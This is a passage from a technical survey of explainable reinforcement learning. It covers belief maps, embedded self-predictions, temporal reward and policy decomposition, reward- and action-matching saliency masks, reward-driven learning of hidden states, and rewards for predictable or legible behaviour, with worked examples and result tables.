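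That multiplication works in general. If R(x, b) is the reward for taking action b in state x, the belief map is *consistent* with the Q-values when:

$$\sum_{x,b} H(s,a)[x,b]\; R(x,b) = Q(s,a)$$

Yau and colleagues prove by induction that the tables stay consistent throughout training if both start at zero. At the start, both sides of the equation are 0. If the equation holds before an update, it also holds afterwards. This is because both updates keep a share 1 − α of the old value and add a share α of the target, and multiplying the map's target by the rewards gives the Q-learning target: 𝟏 becomes r, and the next state's map becomes the next state's Q-value.

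Because consistency holds at every step, the map is informative even when the agent is wrong. If poor training data made a Q-value too low, the map contains the mistaken expectations that add up to that low value. The proof requires the reward to be a deterministic function of the current state and action.

The guarantee does not hold for deep networks. Their weights start at random, so the equation is initially false. A randomly filled table would still become accurate eventually, but networks also break the induction, because a gradient step changes a network's output for many states at once and a separate map network need not change in proportion. Yau and colleagues warn that a deep agent's map could therefore attribute the wrong intention to the agent.

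The belief map doesn't change the agent's choices, so it doesn't reduce return, but it takes a lot of memory. In one test, the agent had 162 states and two actions, so it had 324 Q-values, and a full set of belief maps had 324 × 324 = 104,976 entries. An older technique called the successor representation also records expected visits, though its purpose is to help agents learn in changing environments.

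### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

In blackjack, a player draws cards to get close to 21 without going over. Yau and colleagues trained an agent on 500,000 games and looked at its map for drawing a card with a hand of 10 against a dealer's 7. The map peaked at 20, which makes sense because tens and picture cards all count as 10. Low totals had little weight because the agent expected to keep drawing until its total was high.

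They also trained a weaker agent on a small, fixed set of stored experience. With a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, its map put more weight on eventually going bust than the good agent's map did, which explains why the weaker agent tended to stop drawing early. A forward simulation would show the cautious play but not the overestimated risk of going bust that caused it.

In Cartpole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the belief map differed from the simulation in another way. The simulator is deterministic, so repeating a run from the same state produces the same path. But the agent saw only a coarse version of the state, with positions and speeds sorted into a few bins, so its belief map spread over many possible futures while the simulation followed one. The Q-values rebuilt from the map matched the learned ones except for rounding errors.

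In the taxi task, an agent fetches a passenger and drives to a destination. Early in an episode, the map overlaid several possible routes, then narrowed to the shortest one as the taxi got closer. In one state, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two separate routes of equal value, a natural example of the ambiguity in the theorem. The maps of a DQN were fuzzier but showed similar intentions.

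Yau and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best on small problems that can be drawn as a grid on a page. They suggest recording human concepts instead of raw states. A chess agent could then explain a move by reporting that it expects the move to lead to a pinned knight.

### Building the choice out of predictions

A *general value function* (GVF) predicts how much of any chosen feature F will accumulate under a policy:

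$$Q_F^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, a_0 = a\Big]$$

If F is the reward, the GVF is the ordinary Q-value. If F is 1 for a single state-action pair and 0 otherwise, the GVF is one entry of a belief map. If F is 1 whenever the lander fires its main engine and 0 otherwise, the GVF predicts the discounted number of frames in which the engine will fire.

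To give such forecasts a part in the agent's choice, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, make the agent calculate its Q-values from them. In their *embedded self-prediction* (ESP) model, one network predicts the GVFs of features that people have chosen, and a second network, C, combines the predictions into a Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) = C\big(Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

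Training is circular, because the GVFs predict what will happen under the agent's policy, and the policy depends on the GVFs. Lin and colleagues handle this with target networks, the older copies that DQN already uses. At each step, the target copy picks the best next action a⁺, and both networks learn from it:

1. The GVF network moves towards F + γQ_F(s′, a⁺), using only the features.
2. The combining network moves towards r + βQ(s′, a⁺), using only the reward, where β is the reward's own discount factor.

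Training does not use the error in the Q-value to update the GVF network. If it did, it could turn a fuel forecast into some other number that was useful for choosing actions.

Lin and colleagues prove that a tabular version converges to the best policy, with GVFs as accurate as desired, if the target copies stay fixed for long enough between updates. The features must also be rich enough to satisfy *Bellman sufficiency*, which means that if the combining table treats two state-action pairs' updated predictions as the same, their updated Q-values must be equal. A lander whose only feature was fuel would not meet this condition, since a safe landing and a crash can use the same amount of fuel. The proof does not cover neural networks.

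### Sharing out the credit

If C simply added its inputs with fixed weights, a person could read the reasons for a choice directly, as in reward decomposition. A neural network has no fixed weights of that kind, because the effect of one prediction can depend on the others. Lin and colleagues use *integrated gradients*, which average the slope of C along a straight line from the rejected action's predictions to the chosen action's:

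$$\theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\big(x_b + u\,(x_a - x_b)\big)\, du$$

Here x_a and x_b are the two sets of predictions. Multiplying each average slope θᵢ by the difference in prediction i gives that feature's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the gap between the Q-values.

Suppose C multiplies the chance of landing by the points for landing. Firing the engine gives a chance of 0.8 and 100 points, so its value is 80. Waiting gives 0.6 and 120 points, so its value is 72. Along the straight line from waiting to firing, the points average 110 and the chance averages 0.7. The better chance contributes 110 × 0.2 = 22, and the lower points contribute 0.7 × (−20) = −14. These sum to 8, the full gap between the two values. The split depends on the path. Changing the chance first and the points second would give 24 and −16, which also sum to 8. When there are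 many features, Lin and colleagues shorten the list of contributions with the minimal sufficient explanation that earlier work used for reward components.

Basing the agent's choices on human-defined features did not hurt performance in their tests. They compared ESP with an ordinary DQN and with a DQN that had the same two-part network but no feature training, using ten runs of each. On Lunar Lander and cartpole, the agents' performance was statistically indistinguishable. In Tug of War, a strategy game built in StarCraft 2 with thousands of possible actions, an ESP agent with 17 features won nearly every game. The two-part DQN consistently failed to learn when the first part of its network could pass only 17 numbers to the second, probably because it had no training on what those numbers should represent.

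The forecasts were also accurate by the end of training when compared with simulated games. In cartpole, the error rose sharply before it fell. An untrained agent drops the pole almost immediately, so its future is easy to predict, and prediction gets harder as the agent improves.

Some explanations exposed flaws in agents that otherwise played well. One cartpole agent near the right edge of its track sensibly pushed left, and according to its explanation, it did so because of the edge. In the mirror-image position near the left edge, it pushed left again, towards failure. According to that explanation, it was trying to keep the pole upright, which suggests that the agent had not learned how much the left edge matters. In Tug of War, an agent facing a heavy attack on its bottom base spent almost nothing on defence and lost. It chose this because it predicted that it would do damage in the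 top lane. Lin and colleagues found that it had probably never lost to such an attack in training.

### When the rewards arrive

Belief maps and GVFs add up everything over time, so they don't show the order of events. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* illustrates the loss with a drone that can fly up or down. Flying up leads to one treasure chest worth 4 points, and flying down leads to four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. *Temporal reward decomposition* (TRD) replaces each Q-value with a list of the discounted rewards that the agent expects at each step:

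| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone prefers the coins only because most of them come sooner, which a reader could not tell from the two Q-values alone.

A TRD network has N + 1 outputs for each action. The first N are the expected rewards at the next N steps, and the last is the expected sum of all later rewards. By the linearity of expectation, the outputs add up to the Q-value, so the agent can choose actions as before.

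Training the sum with the ordinary Q-learning loss doesn't work. That loss would be just as low if the network put all 3.52 points at step 0, and in experiments it failed to produce the right list. TRD gives each output its own target instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = (q_0 - r)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\big(q_i - \gamma q'_{i-1}\big)^2 + \big(q_N - \gamma(q'_{N-1} + q'_N)\big)^2$$

The q terms are the outputs for the current state and action, and the q′ terms are those for the next state and its best action. A reward that is three steps away now will be two steps away after the next move, so each target comes from one place earlier in the next state's list. After the drone moves down once, its list starts 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86. Multiplying by 0.95 and shifting each value one place later gives 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, as in the table. The last target merges two outputs so that rewards beyond the end of the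 list are still counted.

A long forecast needs many outputs, but a designer can reduce the number by grouping neighbouring steps. For example, the next 30 steps can be covered by six outputs of five steps each instead of thirty outputs of one step each, though the forecast is then somewhat less precise about timing.

### Retraining a finished agent

The same work tested TRD on three Atari games, starting from existing DQN agents. Each served as a teacher. A new TRD agent first learned from the teacher's stored experience, with an extra loss for imitating its choices, and then played the game itself. With N at 25, the new agents scored slightly higher than their teachers:

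| Game | Teacher | TRD agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores come from a single training seed, so they show that TRD agents can match their teachers, but they don't show that TRD improves play. Across three seeds and a range of settings, the agents came close to their teachers' scores, and longer lists did no visible harm. Training ran about 10% slower (248 steps per second, down from 274), partly because the teacher also had to process each step.

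The lists match how the games work. In Space Invaders the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, and in Breakout about every 15. Nearby rewards appeared as sharp peaks, while distant ones spread over several steps because their timing was less certain. In Seaquest, a submarine game, comparing the lists for firing and waiting showed that the agent expected firing to bring a reward slightly sooner and make no difference after that.

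In the thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) suggests using the retrained agent either to replace the original or to explain it. Replacement is safer because the list then comes from the agent that makes the decisions. If the retrained agent is used to explain the original, the explanation is only as good as its imitation of the original. It also can't show what the original learned to expect during its own training, because the retrained agent learned its list separately.

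Towers also notes that TRD gives little information when rewards are rare, because the final output combines all rewards beyond N steps. To help readers without technical training, the thesis uses the language model GPT-4o to summarize the list in one sentence, which can introduce errors. In these games an expected reward can be read as a probability, so a peak of 0.27 in Breakout means about a 27% chance of breaking a brick at that step, but GPT-4o described this as a high level of confidence.

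### The probability of each event at each step

*Temporal policy decomposition* (TPD) applies the same idea to any outcome a person cares about. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, define the expected future outcome as the average value of an outcome o exactly h steps after an action:

$$O_h^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[o(s_h, a_h, s_{h+1}) \,\big|\, s_0 = s, a_0 = a\big]$$

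If an outcome o is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its expected value at a given step is the probability of the event at that step. Discounting these expected values and adding them over all steps gives the outcome's general value function (GVF).

TPD learns the expected outcome at each future step indirectly. It first learns how much of the outcome will accumulate over fixed horizons of one step, two steps, and so on. The target for a horizon of h steps is the outcome just observed plus the discounted total for h − 1 steps from the next state. TPD then subtracts neighbouring totals to isolate each step. For example, if a taxi's expected number of refuelling stops is 0.3 over its first five steps and 0.7 over its first six, without discounting, the chance of refuelling at the sixth step is 0.4.

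The indirect route lets TPD learn about actions that the policy would avoid, which is necessary for comparing actions. Averaging what happened h steps later would require episodes in which the agent followed its own policy throughout, but each fixed-horizon update requires only one real step, which can be exploratory. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the method converges in the tabular case under the usual conditions for Q-learning. Each horizon depends only on the one before it, so they can prove convergence one horizon at a time, starting from a single step.

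They tested TPD on a taxi task, modified so that each move uses a unit of fuel and one move in ten fails because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the explanation showed the taxi collecting its passenger at steps 4 to 5 and finishing at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and collecting its passenger only around step 18. An engineer could see the exact fuel level at which the policy changes. In another state, the policy chose a direct route with about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. An engineer who found that too risky could raise the penalty for running out.

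The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, but some individual errors were large. On a scale where 1 means certainty, the largest error averaged up to 0.28 for actions the policy chose and up to 0.78 for actions it rejected. Ruggeri and colleagues call the explanations reliable, which is fair for a typical state, but a comparison with a rejected action could occasionally be badly wrong. They could measure these errors only because the task is small enough to calculate the correct answers exactly.

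### What each method asks of the designer

TPD differs from the other learned methods in when its predictors are trained. Ruggeri and colleagues trained the taxi's policy first and the predictors afterwards, so training the predictors didn't change the policy. *TalkToAgent* groups TPD with TRD as approaches that require retraining the agent, but Ruggeri and colleagues' experiments didn't require this.

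| Method | What the designer supplies | Question it answers | Role in the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | A simulator | What will the finished agent do? | None |
| Belief map | A small set of states | Which states did the agent come to expect? | None |
| ESP | Features that people understand | Which forecasts made this action better? | Determines the Q-values |
| TRD | A number of steps and a grouping | When does the agent expect its rewards? | Adds up to the Q-value |
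| TPD | Outcomes, a horizon and further experience | How likely is each event at each step? | None |

ESP requires the most effort from the designer, because poor features can limit how well the agent plays. Lin and colleagues argue that this effort is often reasonable, since many simulators already provide suitable variables such as speed or fuel. TRD requires no knowledge of the task, but its lists contain only rewards, so a person who sees a peak ten steps ahead still has to work out whether it stands for a coin or a landing.

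Designers can combine the methods to fill such gaps. TPD can forecast each reward component separately, which shows what kind of reward the agent expects and when. TalkToAgent's simulated runs give the same breakdown. If an agent works in the physical world and has no good simulator, the predictors have to learn from real experience. TPD's comparisons between actions then depend on the agent sometimes trying actions that are worse according to its policy.

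## Which inputs and internal states does the reward depend on?

Component Q-values and forecasts describe what an agent expects to receive, but they don't show which parts of its input it relies on. Many agents see only images, so an engineer would want to know which pixels matter. A common tool for this is a *mask*, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that dims unimportant pixels when multiplied with the image. The usual approach is to look for a small mask that leaves the agent's action unchanged. Looking for one that leaves the reward unchanged can produce a different mask.

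### Masks that preserve the action

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, built SSINet, a network that learns a mask for a finished agent. They first trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They then recorded 50,000 of its states and actions, froze the agent, and trained SSINet to produce a mask m(s) for each image s:

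$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert \pi(s_i \odot m(s_i)) - \pi(s_i) \big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \big\lVert m(s_i) \big\rVert_1$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term, *action matching*, is small when the agent acts the same way on the masked image as on the full one. The second term adds up the mask's values, so showing more of the image increases the loss. Without it, a mask of all 1s would match every action and explain nothing. The trade-off weight α sets how much accuracy the explanation loses in exchange for showing less of the image. It has no effect on the agent's return because the agent is frozen.

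Much of the testing took place in Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the agent sees the road through a camera. The masks kept the lane lines and hid most of the background. Raising α narrowed the visible area to the inner edges of the nearest lines. Because the mask is applied by multiplication, a black pixel, which is already zero, looks the same whether the mask shows it or hides it. An important object in the Atari game Tennis is black, so Shi and colleagues had to brighten every pixel slightly.

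The agent also received more reward with masked images than with full ones on nine of ten road layouts. This suggests that the masks changed some of its actions, perhaps by hiding unfamiliar scenery that would have distracted it.

### The case for matching rewards

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), three of whom helped create SSINet, argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that action matching explains the neural network but not the agent, whose goal is reward. In their first example, a car can avoid an oncoming vehicle by steering left by 0.12 or 0.15. Both actions earn the same reward, but a mask that has to reproduce 0.15 exactly must keep details that affect only the last 0.03.

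In their other example, an agent sees several balls and moves right, in one task to catch the middle ball and in another to avoid the left one. Yang and colleagues say action matching would highlight the same pixels in both cases. This argument is weaker because the two tasks would produce differently trained networks. If these networks responded to different balls, hiding a ball would affect their actions differently, and action matching could detect that.

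Their method, *RL-in-RL*, gives the frozen agent both the full image and the masked one. The agent picks action a from the full image and action ã from the masked image. The environment then returns the reward that each action earns in the same underlying state, and the mask network receives a reward of its own:

$$\tilde{r} = -D\big(R(s,a),\, R(s,\tilde{a})\big)$$

D measures the distance between the two rewards, so r̃ is highest, at zero, when they are equal. The full objective also includes SSINet's penalty on the size of the mask:

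$$J = \mathbb{E}[\tilde{r}] - \alpha \lVert m(s) \rVert_1$$

Suppose that hiding the middle line of a road changes the steering from 0.15 to 0.12 but leaves the reward unchanged. The action-matching loss for hiding the line is ½ × 0.03² = 0.00045, so SSINet keeps the line if the penalty for showing it is less than 0.00045. The reward-matching loss is zero, so RL-in-RL hides the line for any positive α.

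SSINet can backpropagate an error in the action through the agent to the mask because every step in between is differentiable. RL-in-RL learns from the environment's reward, which comes without a gradient with respect to the action. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the mask network and the frozen agent together as a new policy and train the mask network with PPO. PPO needs only the value of the reward because it differentiates the probability of each action, not the reward.

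Each training episode lasts one step because the masked image can lead to a slightly different action, which would put the car in a different place and make later rewards no longer comparable. The mask therefore shows only what affects the next reward. In the Atari game Pong, only 1.36% of steps have a non-zero reward. At a step where every action earns zero, every mask matches the reward perfectly, so only the size penalty affects the mask. Yang and colleagues respond that their masks for Pong and two other games with rare rewards still looked sensible.

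Another version compares rewards over K steps. The masked image determines only the first action, and the frozen agent then acts on full images in both branches. With K = 10, the driving masks highlighted lines further up the road. StateMask, which *RICE* (2024) describes, masks time steps instead of pixels. It searches for steps where a random action could replace the agent's own without changing the return of the whole episode.

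RL-in-RL combines the two families of methods by using a reward-based loss to produce a post-hoc explanation. It therefore can't reduce the agent's performance, but it also can't make the agent itself any less confusing.

### What happens when the lane lines disappear

Yang and colleagues compared four methods by the average return, over five seeds, of policies that received only masked images. Two of the methods belong to older classes of saliency map. These classes are perturbation methods, which alter parts of the image, and gradient methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

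| Game | RL-in-RL | SSINet | Perturbation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

RL-in-RL and SSINet performed about equally well, and both did far better than the older methods. The SSINet, perturbation and gradient scores exactly match those that Shi and colleagues published in 2020, so Yang and colleagues probably reused them. Shi and colleagues had trained new policies on the masked pixels, so their scores show that a mask keeps enough information to learn the game, but not that the original agent used those pixels.

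The driving experiment separates the two principles better. Action matching highlighted the left white line, the middle yellow line and the right white line. RL-in-RL highlighted only the right line, or the left one when no other line was in view. Yang and colleagues then removed one line at a time and ran the original agent with 100 random seeds:

| Line removed | Effect on return |
|---|---|
| Middle yellow | About the same |
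| Left white | Slightly lower |
| Right white | Much lower |

The agent could earn its usual return without the yellow line, as the reward-matching mask implied. To check whether the training algorithm had caused the difference, the team ran action matching with PPO, and the mask again highlighted the yellow line. In further tests, the agent's actions on masked images differed more from its actions on full images when the yellow line was missing, and less when two extra yellow lines were added. The line apparently helps the agent determine the car's exact position, and therefore exactly how to steer.

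Yang and colleagues consider action matching's attention to the yellow line redundant. As further evidence, they trained an agent on roads without that line and found that action matching still highlighted it. This result is less conclusive than they suggest, because a network can react to things it never saw in training. If the unfamiliar line changed the agent's steering, highlighting it was correct.

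The choice of correct mask also depends on the researcher. In 2020, Shi and colleagues marked the right edge line and the centre line by hand as the "true" features of the same simulator, because a human driver would use them. In 2023, a team with some of the same members treated attention to the centre line as a mistake.

Yang and colleagues concede that action matching is better for predicting what the agent will do. They compare the features from reward matching to a safety boundary, because the agent can't perform as expected without them. Action matching is arguably more faithful here, since the yellow line did affect the steering. Reward matching is more useful to an engineer who wants to know which road markings must stay visible.

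### Masks that are part of the agent

An agent can also learn its mask while it learns the task. In *MaDi*, Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2023) put a small mask network in front of an actor-critic agent and trained it on the critic's ordinary loss, with no penalty on the mask's size. Hiding a pixel that the critic needs raises this loss. To train the network to hide everything else, they randomly altered the training images, which made irrelevant pixels a source of noise. The mask network increased the agent's size by only 0.2%.

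This design was meant to help agents ignore distractions, such as a video playing in the background, but it also makes the mask more faithful. The actor and critic receive only the masked image, so a fully hidden pixel can't affect them directly. It could still affect them by changing the mask, which the mask network computes from the whole image.

A single mask doesn't show which reward a pixel matters for. In their work on causal state distillation, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate mask for each reward component. One of their examples is Gopher, a game in which a farmer earns points for hitting a gopher and for filling its holes. A saliency map for the hole-filling Q-value wrongly highlighted the scoreboard, which changes when points are earned but doesn't cause them to be earned. The trained masks instead followed the farmer and the gopher.

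Lu and colleagues also measured what small, separate masks cost in faithfulness. They counted how often the agent chose the same action from the masked state as from the full one, with and without penalties for large or overlapping masks:

| Game | Penalties | State kept | Same action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | No | 49% | 80% |
| Gopher | Yes | 11% | 85% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | No | 93% | 88% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Yes | 44% | 66% |

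The smaller masks were also more faithful in Gopher, but in Ms. Pac-Man they left out information that affected about a third of the agent's choices.

### When reward alone teaches a hidden state

A mask can only highlight what is in the input, but some tasks depend on facts that the agent has to remember. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests whether reward alone makes a network store such facts. Each task contains a hidden *automaton*, a machine that moves between a few states by a fixed rule as symbols arrive. In the parity task, the symbols are 0s and 1s, and the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the environment picks the rest at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward only if the final number of 1s is even.

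These tasks are simple enough that the best possible return can be calculated exactly. Allchin compared each agent's return with that maximum and used a linear probe to read the hidden state from the network's activity. The "probe gain" below is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Networks of the same type reached an accuracy of 1.00 when Allchin trained them directly on the correct states, so a low probe gain means that the agent failed to learn the state even though its network could represent it.

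In the second task below, the symbols form a binary number that must end up divisible by 3. Random play earns 0.67 of the best return on parity and 0.48 on divisibility by 3. A2C is a simpler actor-critic algorithm than PPO.

| Task | Algorithm | Share of best return | Probe gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Parity | PPO | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Divisible by 3 | A2C | 0.51 | 0.02 |
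| Divisible by 3 | PPO | 0.96 | 0.34 |

With five times as much training, A2C reached a return of 0.95 and a probe gain of 0.34 on divisibility by 3, but it made no progress on parity. PPO did worse as the number of states grew. Compared with an agent that had an extra loss for predicting the true state, it achieved 99% of the probe gain on divisibility by 3 but only 31% on divisibility by 11.

Allchin found that a *permutation automaton* is a warning sign, which an engineer can check for before training. In this kind of machine, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, so information about past states is never lost. Parity is one example, because a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves them alone. A machine that records only the last symbol is not a permutation automaton, because each new symbol erases the previous state.

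Permutation automata may be hard because random symbols hide the effect of earlier actions. In parity, one random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about what the agent did before it, unless the agent reacts to that symbol later. Allchin proves that if the agent's later choices don't react in this way, the learning signal for an action s steps before the end shrinks at least as fast as:

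$$\big(c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big)^{s}$$

Here c is the chance that the agent controls a given step, and σ is the share of the difference between states that can remain after one random symbol. With c at 0.5, the factor after ten steps is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, for parity, where σ is 0. It is about 0.37 for divisibility by 5, where σ is about 0.81. The proof applies to an agent that hasn't yet learned to react to the symbols, so it doesn't show that learning is impossible.

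Allchin then trained PPO agents on 153 new, randomly generated automata. The agents failed to learn the state adequately in 86 of the 103 permutation automata, compared with 20 of the other 50. Permutation automata are rarer in practice than in this sample. Allchin extracted seven automata from logs of real processes, such as loan applications and hospital billing, and none was a permutation automaton. However, a barcode checksum is a permutation automaton, and PPO's probe gain on it was only 0.03.

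Agents rarely earned high reward without learning the hidden state. Of the 106 automata whose state they failed to learn, they reached a return of at least 0.85 on only two. But storing the state does not guarantee good choices. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe gain was 0.62 but the return was only 0.41.

### What prediction losses add

An auxiliary loss can train the network to predict what it will observe, which may require it to keep track of the hidden state. To test this on divisibility by 5, Allchin added an extra symbol at each step. The symbol revealed the state one time in ten and was otherwise random. An auxiliary head had to predict the symbol before it appeared.

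| Training | Share of best return | Probe gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| With extra symbols | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| With extra symbols and prediction loss | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra symbols, not the loss. The loss mattered more on sequences longer than those in training, where it raised the return from 0.61 to 0.80. Predicting the extra symbols didn't help when they were pure noise. A prediction loss can only help a model learn the hidden state if its target depends on that state.

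*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks where the agent would be uncertain even with a perfect memory. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other, and the agent can listen for the tiger before it chooses, for a small reward penalty. The best summary of what it has heard is a *belief state*, the probability of each possible situation.

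One study compared a recurrent network trained only on reward with one whose memory was trained only to predict the next observation and reward, while a separate policy network used that memory to choose actions. On the easier tasks, both agents came close to the best possible return, but the predictive agent's memory was closer to the correct belief state. Training on reward alone was enough for good play, but it did not produce a compact memory that people could interpret.

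Kuo and colleagues tested this closeness by translating in both directions, from the agent's memory to the correct belief and back. A probe that works in only one direction can be misleading, because a powerful decoder can extract the belief even from the jumbled history stored in an untrained recurrent network. On the hardest tiger task, and on another task where the agent had to pay for information, only the predictive agent approached the best return. Training the memory on reward as well did not make its contents clearer. These tasks are all small enough to calculate the correct beliefs, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

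### Giving features a meaning in advance

Prediction losses don't determine which part of the network will store which fact. François-Lavet, Precup and colleagues (2019), in *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations*, let the designer influence this. Their agent, CRAR, compresses an image into a few numbers called features and learns how each action changes them. An optional interpretability loss encourages an action to change the features in a direction the designer chose:

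$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{interpr}} = -\cos\big(\tau(x,a)_{0:n},\, v(a)\big)$$

Here x is the compressed state, τ(x, a) is the predicted change in its features after action a, and v(a) is the chosen direction for the first n features. The loss is lowest when the two directions agree, because their cosine is then 1.

In a game of catching falling objects, the designers chose the vector (1, 1) for one action and (−1, 1) for the other. The first feature then rose or fell depending on the action, while the second rose with time. In a small maze, the loss helped organise the features using 5,000 random moves and no reward.

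CRAR's interpretability loss is therefore not reward-based. It makes features easier to name by tying them to actions, but a feature that tracks the agent's position does not show whether position affects the return. The evidence that the features are interpretable comes from plots, not tests with people.

### Feature weights that feed back into the reward

Kim, Jang and Han (2025), in *VRAIL*, connect named features to reward directly. Their method alternates between training a DQN and fitting a simple formula to the values it has learned. In the linear version, the formula gives each feature a weight:

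$$\hat{V}(s) = w^{\top}x_s$$

The vector x_s lists the features of state s, and a large positive weight means that a feature tends to go with a high expected return. A quadratic version also gives weights to pairs of features. The estimate then changes the reward for the next round of training:

$$r' = r + \gamma \hat{V}(s') - \hat{V}(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping, a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose picking up a passenger raises a taxi's estimated value from 3 to 8. With γ at 0.99, the agent gets a bonus of 0.99 × 8 − 3 = 4.92 for the pickup, before it completes the trip.

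VRAIL was tested only on the taxi task, with 19 features and ten seeds per method. In the linear version, "passenger in the taxi" received the largest weight, which makes sense because the taxi must pick up its passenger before it can complete the task.

| Method | Runs that succeeded | Average epochs to reach a reward of +5 |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8 of 10 | 718 |
| Linear VRAIL | 10 of 10 | 736 |
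| Quadratic VRAIL | 9 of 10 | 660 |

The linear version is the easiest to read, but it was slightly slower than DQN. The only evidence that it is more reliable is that two DQN runs failed. If the methods were equally reliable, two failures would both be DQN runs about 24% of the time.

The weights also describe the fitted formula, not the network that chooses the actions. A linear formula can't express that being in a certain corner is good only when the passenger is waiting there, although the quadratic version can. Kim, Jang and Han also tried a version of the task with rewards only for arrivals and illegal actions, and report that it "didn't work well at all". A learned bonus for progress would be most useful when rewards are sparse, so this failure limits what we can conclude from the taxi results.

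## Can an agent be rewarded for behaviour that people can predict or read?

Component Q-values, forecasts and masks give people something to study besides the agent's behaviour. Some researchers instead reward the agent for acting in ways that an observer can follow without an explanation.

Suppose a robot has to leave a hall by the right-hand of two doors, which are 2 metres apart and 5 metres ahead. If the robot drives straight to its door, a person who knows where it is going can predict the whole path, but a person who doesn't know has to wait to see which door it is heading for, because the straight paths to the two doors start out almost the same. If the robot swings out to the right first, the second person can identify the door sooner, but the first person sees a detour they didn't expect.

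The straight path is more *predictable* and the curved path is more *legible*. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) defines predictable motion as what a person would expect if they already knew the goal, and legible motion as motion that lets a person infer an unknown goal early. According to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), exaggerated motion can make a robot more legible but less predictable.

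### Rewarding predictable paths

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent no reason to be predictable, and soft actor-critic (SAC) even pays it to vary its actions. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, add a penalty for uncertainty about where the agent will go next. They measure this with entropy, which is 0 when an outcome is certain and log n when n outcomes are equally likely. The *entropy rate* is the average entropy of the next state, given the current one, over an endless run. Their method, Predictability-Aware RL (PARL), subtracts it from the return:

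$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big] - k\,\bar{h}^{\pi}$$

Here h̄ is the entropy rate under policy π, and k is the trade-off weight.

To learn from this penalty, the agent needs a cost for each step. The obvious choice is the *local entropy*, the uncertainty about the next state from state s:

$$l^{\pi}(s) = -\sum_{s'} P_{\pi}(s' \mid s)\,\log P_{\pi}(s' \mid s)$$

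Standard algorithms require a reward that depends only on the state and the action, but this cost also depends on the policy, because the probability of reaching s′ depends on how often the policy picks each action. Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left or right, and both turns always work. A robot that always turns left has a local entropy of 0 there, and so does one that always turns right. A robot that picks at random has a local entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. No fixed cost per action can produce all three values, because each turn would have to cost 0, and the random robot's average cost would then also be 0.

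PARL therefore uses a surrogate that leaves the policy out:

$$\hat{l}(s,a) = -\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\log P(s' \mid s,a)$$

The surrogate measures only the uncertainty that remains once the agent has picked an action. At the junction it is 0 for both turns. On average it can't exceed the local entropy, because mixing actions never makes the next state easier to guess. The two are equal for a deterministic policy, which doesn't mix actions.

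This is enough to show that minimising the surrogate also minimises the true entropy rate. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy π̂ has the lowest surrogate rate, written h̄ₛ. For any other policy π:

$$\bar{h}^{\hat{\pi}} = \bar{h}_s^{\hat{\pi}} \le \bar{h}_s^{\pi} \le \bar{h}^{\pi}$$

The first step holds because π̂ is deterministic, the second because π̂ minimises the surrogate, and the third because the surrogate rate never exceeds the true rate.

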